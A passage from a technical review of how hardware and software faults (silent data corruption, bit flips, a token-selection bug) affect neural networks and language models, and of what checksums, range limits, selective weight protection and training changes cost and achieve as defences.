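In one case, Salpekar and colleagues traced the corruption to 32 consecutive weights in a single expert of a model with two trillion weights. Their values had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The beam tests found similar blocks of neighbouring errors. But a jump that large could do harm almost anywhere in the model, so the case is not evidence that the model had depended on those 32 weights.

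### Training on defective machines

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service because they made silent errors. The researchers trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. Healthy machines all gave exactly the same results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

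In a comparison of the output of every attention and feed-forward block, three machines made no errors, while the worst got 2.9% of its attention values wrong. Even on that machine, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss was almost the same on the faulty machines as on the healthy one, but the faulty machines' weights gradually drifted away from the healthy machine's. Most drifted at a similar rate, regardless of how often their machine made errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly pushed training onto a different path, which could lead to an equally good model.

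Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on question-answering tasks usually went well on faulty machines too. In the three tasks reported in detail, accuracy was generally close to that of the model fine-tuned on the healthy machine. The two models' answers also differed less than when the researchers changed only the order of the training data.

One model that should have reached 90.8% on CosmosQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, ended with 0%. Its loss had risen sharply near the end of training, too late to recover. In other runs, the loss rose earlier and came back down.

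The machine that ruined this model got only about two in a billion attention values wrong in the block-by-block test, while the machine that got 2.9% wrong produced a model that scored 90.6% on the same task. When and where an error occurs may therefore matter more than how often errors occur. This would fit a network with choke points, but Ma and colleagues don't identify which values were wrong when the loss rose. They attribute the failure to some training tasks having a sharper loss surface, on which a small disturbance can have a large effect.

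### A software fault in token selection

A network can also fail at a choke point even when its weights are intact and its hardware works. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three software faults that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration. The other two affected token selection, the step that uses the network's scores to choose the next piece of text.

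A configuration error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The second involved a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Any mistakes the shortcut made were supposed to affect only unlikely tokens, but a fault in the compiler (the program that translates code into chip instructions) sometimes made it return completely wrong results, which could drop the most probable token from the list of candidates. Anthropic exposed the fault when it removed an earlier workaround that had hidden it.

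Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, "Lyon" 6% and all other tokens a combined 4%. If the software drops "Paris" and rescales the rest, "Lyon" has a 60% chance of being the next token. This can happen even if every layer works correctly, and the layers' redundancy can't correct the mistake because it happens after they have finished.

Every token in a response goes through token selection, and no later layer can correct the choice before it becomes part of the text and input for all the tokens that follow. If selection fails at one token in a thousand, a 500-token response has a 39% chance of containing at least one failure.

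Claude often recovers from an isolated wrong token, which is partly why Anthropic's tests missed the problems. The greater danger is that many servers run the same token-selection code, so one fault can affect all of them and extra servers provide no protection. Using different software did provide some protection. The two selection faults arose in code for Google's TPU chips and did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms.

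Anthropic resolved the selection faults by reversing the software changes and replacing the shortcut with an exact method. The weights did not need repair.

### Gaps in the records

Published counts of silent errors include only those that somebody noticed, so the six cases in the Llama 3 report are a minimum. One of the machines that Ma and colleagues tested made errors throughout the tests while its training loss stayed identical to that of the healthy machine, so an operator who watched only the loss would have missed them all.

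Companies also choose what to publish. Both detailed counts of training interruptions come from Meta. Anthropic reports that its routing fault affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour, but gives no such figure for the two selection faults. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues published only relative error rates for the GPUs they tested, to protect commercially sensitive information.

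The most serious gap for the study of choke points is that reports usually identify the faulty component, such as a GPU or its memory, but rarely the layer or weight it corrupted. The case of the 32 weights in one expert is an exception. Field data therefore can't establish whether faults in super weights or super experts have ever caused a failure in a deployed model.

### An estimate for 100,000 GPUs

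Beam measurements allow a rough estimate of how many harmful errors neutrons cause in a large fleet. The sensitivity of a chip is expressed as an area: the number of errors divided by the number of neutrons per square centimetre. *Calculation of the High-Energy Neutron Flux for Anticipating Errors and Recovery Techniques* (2022) gives 4.8 × 10^−7 cm² for silent errors in the K20X, an old Nvidia GPU. At sea level, the expected number per GPU each year is

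4.8 × 10^−7 cm² × 13 neutrons per cm² per hour × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.055

A fleet of 100,000 such GPUs would have about 5,500 silent errors a year. If 21–27% of them change the answer, as in YOLOv3, the fleet would have roughly 1,100 to 1,500 harmful errors a year, or one per GPU every 70 to 90 years.

This calculation assumes that all the GPUs run nonstop at sea level, that they are as sensitive as the K20X, and that faults harm language models about as often as they harm an object detector. Newer chips are built differently and could be more or less sensitive.

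The calculation uses 0.055 as the rate with ECC on. If that is the rate without ECC, the fleet's total should be lower. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that ECC reduced silent errors by 14–22% in image models but about tenfold in plain matrix multiplication. A tenfold reduction would leave 110 to 150 harmful errors a year, so the estimate ranges from about 110 to 1,500.

Meta counted six detected cases for Llama 3 in about 2,400 GPU-years, which corresponds to 250 a year in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs. For the later job, Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, the job's 678 interruptions would have taken about 74 days, and its 37 numerical cases would correspond to about 570 a year in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs.

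These figures fall within the estimated range but don't confirm it, because a real fleet has both defective servers and random neutron strikes. The beam estimate covers only the strikes, while Meta counted detected problems, many of which came from a few defective servers.

Very few random neutron strikes would hit a super weight. Suppose each of the fleet's 5,500 silent errors a year flipped one random bit in the stored 16-bit weights of a model with seven billion weights, one of them a super weight. A flip would hit the super weight about once in 1.3 million years, while about 340 flips a year would hit the highest exponent bit of some weight. Most accidental damage from neutrons should therefore come from ordinary weights and values, not from the parts ablation identifies as critical.

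Defective chips, by contrast, make errors repeatedly. The worst of Ma and colleagues' machines got about 0.2% of its feed-forward outputs wrong. If those errors were spread evenly, the machine would corrupt the output that a super weight dominates about once in every 440 times it computed that output, although many of the errors might be too small to matter.

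## Tests of protection: what redundancy buys and costs

Engineers can protect every part of a network or only the parts whose failure would do the most damage. Protecting everything covers choke points that nobody has found yet, but it requires far more resources.

### Copies and majority votes

The simplest protection is to run the whole network three times and take von Neumann's majority vote. If each run independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Voting takes three times the computation, and three times the memory if each run has its own copy of the weights. Two runs take less computation, but if they disagree, the system has to start again because there is no majority to show which one is right. *ReaLM* (2025) rates redundant circuits high for detecting errors but low for hardware efficiency.

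Voting fails when the runs share the cause of the error. If all three read a corrupted weight from the same memory, they make the same mistake, so the vote doesn't catch it. Separate copies of the weights prevent this, but they don't protect against software faults. The compiler fault that sometimes dropped the most probable token from Claude's candidates could have affected all three runs, since they would have used the same code.

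Redundant parts of a network can still fail together if they depend on the same parameters. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that adds extra classifiers at several depths of an image network and picks one at random to answer each input. Disabling ResNet-18 took a median of four bit flips without the defence and six with it. Nearly all the classifiers depended on the same few groups of parameters, so they failed together.

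### Checksums

A checksum can detect an error in a matrix multiplication without repeating all of it. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and weight matrix W has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by W gives (62, 72), which should match the column sums of Y: 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a bit flip turns the 50 into 114, the second column adds up to 136 instead of 72, and the mismatch triggers a recalculation. Real networks use rounded numbers, so the two sums usually differ slightly even without a fault. The check has to allow for this difference, and errors below the limit go unnoticed.

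This check misses corrupted weights. If the 5 in W had already become 13, both calculations would use 13 and give 94 for the first column. One remedy is to store the row sums of W, here 11 and 15, while the weights are known to be good. The first row of Y should add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, but with the bad weight it is (27, 22), which adds up to 49.

The column check adds as much computation as one more row of A, so its relative overhead is smaller when A has more rows. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it adds about 0.1% more multiplications. When a model generates one token at a time for a single user, A has only one row, so the check roughly doubles the work. The version with stored row sums avoids this.

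Huang and colleagues applied column checks only to multiplications that shrink a vector or keep its size, such as the down-projection. They left unchecked the multiplications that expand a vector, which had tolerated faults best in their tests. This recovered from 80.0% (Gemma on HumanEval) to 90.3% (Phi on GSM8K) of the accuracy lost to faults. The protected multiplications make up 31–32% of the matrix work.

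That share is estimated from operation counts, not measured running time. Selective checks need about a third of the operations that checking everything would, which doesn't mean the model runs a third slower. The actual delay could be larger than the counts suggest, because checksums also read from memory, and memory access is already the main bottleneck when language models run.

Others reduce the overhead in hardware. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents a single check for a whole attention calculation, including the step that makes the attention weights sum to one. The check adds 5.3% to the chip's area and less than 1.9% to its energy use. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) describes a circuit that recalculates only when errors are large or frequent enough to noticeably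 degrade the output. Someone first has to decide how much degradation is acceptable for each task, because a limit that suits one may be too loose for another.

### Repeating one token and calculating with integers

Faults during the first output token are particularly harmful, so Huang and colleagues also tried generating that token twice and starting again if the two versions differed. This caught 82.2% of the harmful computation faults injected before or during the first token and delayed that token by 3.37%. Most of the missed faults went undetected because the second attempt reuses the key-value cache from the first, so if a fault has corrupted the cache, both attempts can produce the same wrong token. The method also needs a model that always picks the most probable token, because with random sampling two fault-free runs can differ.

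Another of their defences is to run Phi's down-projections in 8-bit integers, which limits how far a bit flip can move a value. Each faulty run in the table had one computation fault during the first token.

| Down-projections | ARC, no fault | ARC, fault | BoolQ, no fault | BoolQ, fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 85.20% | 81.76% | 84.00% | 79.35% |
| 8-bit integers | 84.39% | 83.01% | 82.93% | 81.74% |

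On ARC, using integers lowers accuracy by 0.81 points when there is no fault and raises it by 1.25 points when there is one, so it improves average accuracy only if more than 39% of answers are affected by a fault. For BoolQ, the threshold is 31%. Real faults are many orders of magnitude rarer, so fault tolerance alone is a poor reason to use integers, though they may still be worth using to save memory or time.

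Lengthening the prompt with worked examples also helped. Under faults, Phi scored 78.5% on ARC with no examples and 81.8% with ten, while its accuracy without faults stayed fairly stable.

### Limits on values

Range limits target the very large values that exponent flips create. The method in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) records the range of values that selected layers produce on normal inputs, then moves any value outside that range to the nearest limit. If a layer normally produces values between 0 and 20, a corrupted value of 10^38 becomes 20. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) compares this with setting out-of-range values to zero, on the reasoning that removing a corrupted value may be better than keeping a large one.

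In graph neural networks, Wang and colleagues found that limiting the weights let a graph attention network withstand an error rate about a thousand times higher, one flipped bit per thousand instead of one per million. Limiting activations gave about a hundredfold improvement but hardly helped SGC, the simplified network. SGC's only activations are its final scores, where an error can change the answer even if it stays within the normal range.

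Zeroing every activation that contained a flipped bit did more harm than leaving the errors alone. For weights, zeroing worked about as well as range limits, perhaps because a weight is less likely than an activation to carry information needed for the answer.

Wang and colleagues also used each node's neighbours as a rough backup. If a node has the value 6 and its neighbours have 4, 4 and 3, their method lowers the 6 to 4. This worked well on citation graphs, where connected papers tend to be alike, but it could erase correct information on graphs where neighbours usually differ.

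Language models pose another problem for range limits, because a fault-free model may contain spikes in the thousands. A limit for the whole layer has to allow these spikes, so it would also allow an error of 3,000 in a channel whose values are normally near 1. Separate limits for each channel would be tighter.

Abumandour and colleagues found that range limits on activations gave no protection against targeted bit flips in six image networks with 8-bit weights, because the integer arithmetic already kept activations within nearly the same range. Reversing a weight's sign also usually leaves it within its normal range, where a range limit on weights would not catch it.

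*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) builds range limits into memory. GPU memory typically has 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, too few to correct a burst of errors exactly. Restoring an arbitrarily damaged 32-bit value takes at least 64 check bits, but restoring a 4-bit label for the value's range takes only eight. RangeGuard therefore uses the check bits to protect the labels. If a value has left its range, the memory system replaces it with a typical value from that range.

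Without protection, some runs of Llama-3.2-1B collapsed at one flip per ten billion bits, and most did at one per billion. With RangeGuard, the model kept working until the rate reached one flip per million bits. RangeGuard needs no extra storage, but it requires a new memory controller and doesn't correct errors within a range.

### Guarding selected weights

Galil and colleagues used their search for damaging sign flips to choose which weights to protect. They made the sign bits of the highest-ranked weights impossible to flip, then attacked the networks with progressive bit search. The table shows the relative loss of accuracy, averaged over attacks with one to ten flips.

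| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

The paper says that guarding 1% of the weights nullifies the attack on every model, but MobileNet-V2 still lost nearly half its accuracy. For the other three models, the protection takes very little extra storage. Two extra copies of the sign bit for 1% of 32-bit weights add about 0.06% to the model's size, plus a record of which weights have copies.

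People who compress language models protect super weights for a different reason. Rounding to 8 bits divides the range of values into about 255 steps. If one entry of a vector is 1,000 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, each step is about 4 wide, and all the ordinary entries round to the same number. Yu and colleagues removed the large entry before rounding and put it back afterwards. Plain 8-bit rounding raised OLMo-7B's perplexity from 7.51 in 16-bit arithmetic to 8.70, but with their method it rose only to 7.80. The method made little difference in Mistral-7B, where perplexity was 5.25 in 16-bit arithmetic, 5.32 with plain rounding and 5.31 with the large entry protected.

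Protecting the weights themselves takes almost no extra storage. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps four columns of weights in 16 bits, which adds 0.00003 bits per weight in Llama-2-7B. Without this protection, a single column containing a super weight caused 0.020 of the 0.067 increase in loss from compression. *Float8@2bits* (2026) protects more weights, keeping at 8 bits every down-projection in which it finds a super weight. These down-projections take about 6.5 bits per weight after further compression.

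High precision protects a weight from rounding, but it can make a bit flip worse. Most 8-bit networks keep some small groups of parameters in wider formats. Abumandour and colleagues found that in ResNet-18, one random flip in these groups lowered accuracy by a median of 75 points, while a flip in the 8-bit weights typically did nothing. A super weight kept in float16 has exponent bits that a flip can corrupt, so it needs copies as well as high precision. Yu and colleagues list at most six super weights for any model, and three copies of each would take up 36 bytes.

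### Can training create redundancy?

Dropout gives a network a reason to spread its work. At each training step it switches off a random share p of the neurons and scales up the others to compensate. If the output is a sum of neuron values x_i with weights w_i, dropout adds on average

extra squared error = p/(1 − p) × Σ (w_i × x_i)²

In the earlier example of 100 neurons that all have the value 1, the sum of the squared weights is 0.01 if the weights are even and about 0.25 if one neuron has half the weight. Both networks have the same loss in ordinary training, but dropout penalizes the uneven one about 25 times as much.

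That calculation covers only one layer, so it doesn't show that dropout prevents choke points in large models. Dropout trains a network to cope with missing neurons, not with enormous wrong values, and it doesn't directly push the network to back up neurons that it never switches off. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for redundancy. A useful test would be to train the same language model with and without dropout, then compare how many weights or neurons each version can lose.

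Training with injected faults goes further by also exposing the network to corrupted values, but rare faults would almost never affect a super weight. If each of a million training steps corrupted one random weight out of seven billion, the chance of ever corrupting a particular weight would be about 1 in 7,000. Corrupting one weight in every thousand at each step would hit a particular weight about 1,000 times, but each step would then contain seven million faults, which could easily prevent the network from learning. *ReaLM* describes fine-tuning with faults as hard to scale, with a prohibitive recovery cost.

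Training a network for another kind of robustness can reduce its tolerance of faults. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small digit classifier on images altered to fool it. The classifier then resisted such images better but tolerated weights stuck at zero less well.

There is some evidence that a later stage of training can spread changes evenly. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B with LoRA, a method that adds a small trained update to each of selected matrices. Freezing the parts of the update that contained its 1,000 largest values made almost no difference to accuracy (62.77% versus 62.72%). This is a weaker test than deleting the values after training, because the other parts could adapt. The original model's super weights were also still there. Training only the largest weights reduced OLMo-7B's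 accuracy on ARC-Easy from 73.3% to about 26%, close to guessing.

Two more direct methods are penalizing uneven weights, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues did, and using architectures without massive activations. Neither has yet been shown to remove single points of failure from a large language model.

### Does compression make networks more fragile?

Pruning, which removes weights, leaves fewer spare parts but also fewer bits for faults to hit. The expected number of harmful flips is

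number of bits × chance that each bit flips × share of flips that do harm

Suppose a model has 100 fatal bits among 50 billion, and pruning removes half the weights without touching any fatal bit. A random flip is then twice as likely to be fatal, but half as many flips occur, so the overall risk stays the same. Pruning raises the risk only if it makes the remaining weights more critical, for example by removing their backups.

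Experiments have given mixed results on whether pruning makes a network more vulnerable to errors. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) cites a study in which an image network became more sensitive to bit flips the more heavily it was pruned, and *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) also reports that errors do more damage after pruning. Dangarikar and Merkel pruned their digit classifier, retrained it, and then set 40% of the remaining weights to zero, but they found no clear effect from pruning.

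| Weights pruned | Accuracy before faults | Accuracy after faults | Standard deviation after faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 70.4% | 31.1 points |
| 20% | 98.4% | 80.9% | 13.8 points |
| 40% | 98.3% | 93.6% | 1.4 points |
| 60% | 98.4% | 89.1% | 7.0 points |
| 80% | 98.3% | 72.4% | 17.0 points |

With only five runs per setting and such large variation, the apparent advantage of moderate pruning may be chance. The test also scales the number of faults to network size, so the most heavily pruned version lost only a fifth as many weights as the unpruned one. The result therefore doesn't show that the pruned version could survive the same number of faults.

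Storing weights in fewer bits has a similar trade-off. A 4-bit weight stored in an 8-bit byte leaves four bits unused, and flips there do no harm. *SPINE* (2026) found that packing weights to remove these unused bits lowered resilience. This would be expected if the number of flips is fixed, because more of them hit useful bits. If each bit instead has a fixed chance of flipping, packing halves the total number of flips, and the number that hit useful bits stays the same.

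Quantization, which replaces floating-point weights with integers, usually helps against random bit flips because it removes most of the exponent bits. *The Weight of a Bit* found that 8-bit integers offered the best trade-off among the formats tested. In Abumandour and colleagues' image networks, 8-bit weights held up to 99.8% of the parameter bits, so a random flip rarely hit the more fragile remaining bits.

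Neither Su and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues tested the network with faults after removing experts, so there is no direct evidence of how removal affects reliability. Removing rarely used experts eliminates bits whose corruption often wouldn't matter. Each remaining expert then processes more tokens, so a fault in one may do more harm. Injecting faults at the same rate per bit before and after removal would show which effect is larger.

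### What selective protection misses

Selective protection works only as well as the search that chose which parts to protect. Guarding the largest weights of Llama-3.2-1B, for example, would have missed its super weights. It may be better to compare each weight with others in its column. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* selects columns whose largest weight is at least 1,000 times the median, and this recovered the known super weights of three Llama models without running them. But this method finds only weights that stand out within their column, and some of the fatal bits that Liu and Chen confirmed were in other kinds of matrices.

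The choice also depends on which faults the researchers injected. Huang and colleagues' rule for checksums would leave out the output layer, which expands a vector into scores for the whole vocabulary. They never injected faults there, but Chai and colleagues did and found it the most vulnerable component. The 80–90% recovery therefore applies only to faults inside the blocks, not to all GPU faults.

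A defence can also protect against one kind of error but not another. Weight scaling stores each weight multiplied by a constant, say 10, and divides by 10 before use. If an error adds 1 to the stored number, the weight changes by only 0.1. But if an error flips the sign of a stored 5, the weight changes from 0.5 to −0.5, as it would without scaling. Galil and colleagues confirmed that scaling gave no protection against their sign flips.

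Even a successful test may cover only the faults that the defence can handle. *SANAI* (2026) protects the layers of ResNet-18 that contain its most critical 1% of weights. These layers make up 24.8% of the model, and protecting them kept accuracy at 95.0% when 6% of bits were wrong. Extending the protection to the next 8% of weights doubled the number of check bits without improving the result. But SANAI stores its check bits in the weights of other layers, and the test included no errors there.
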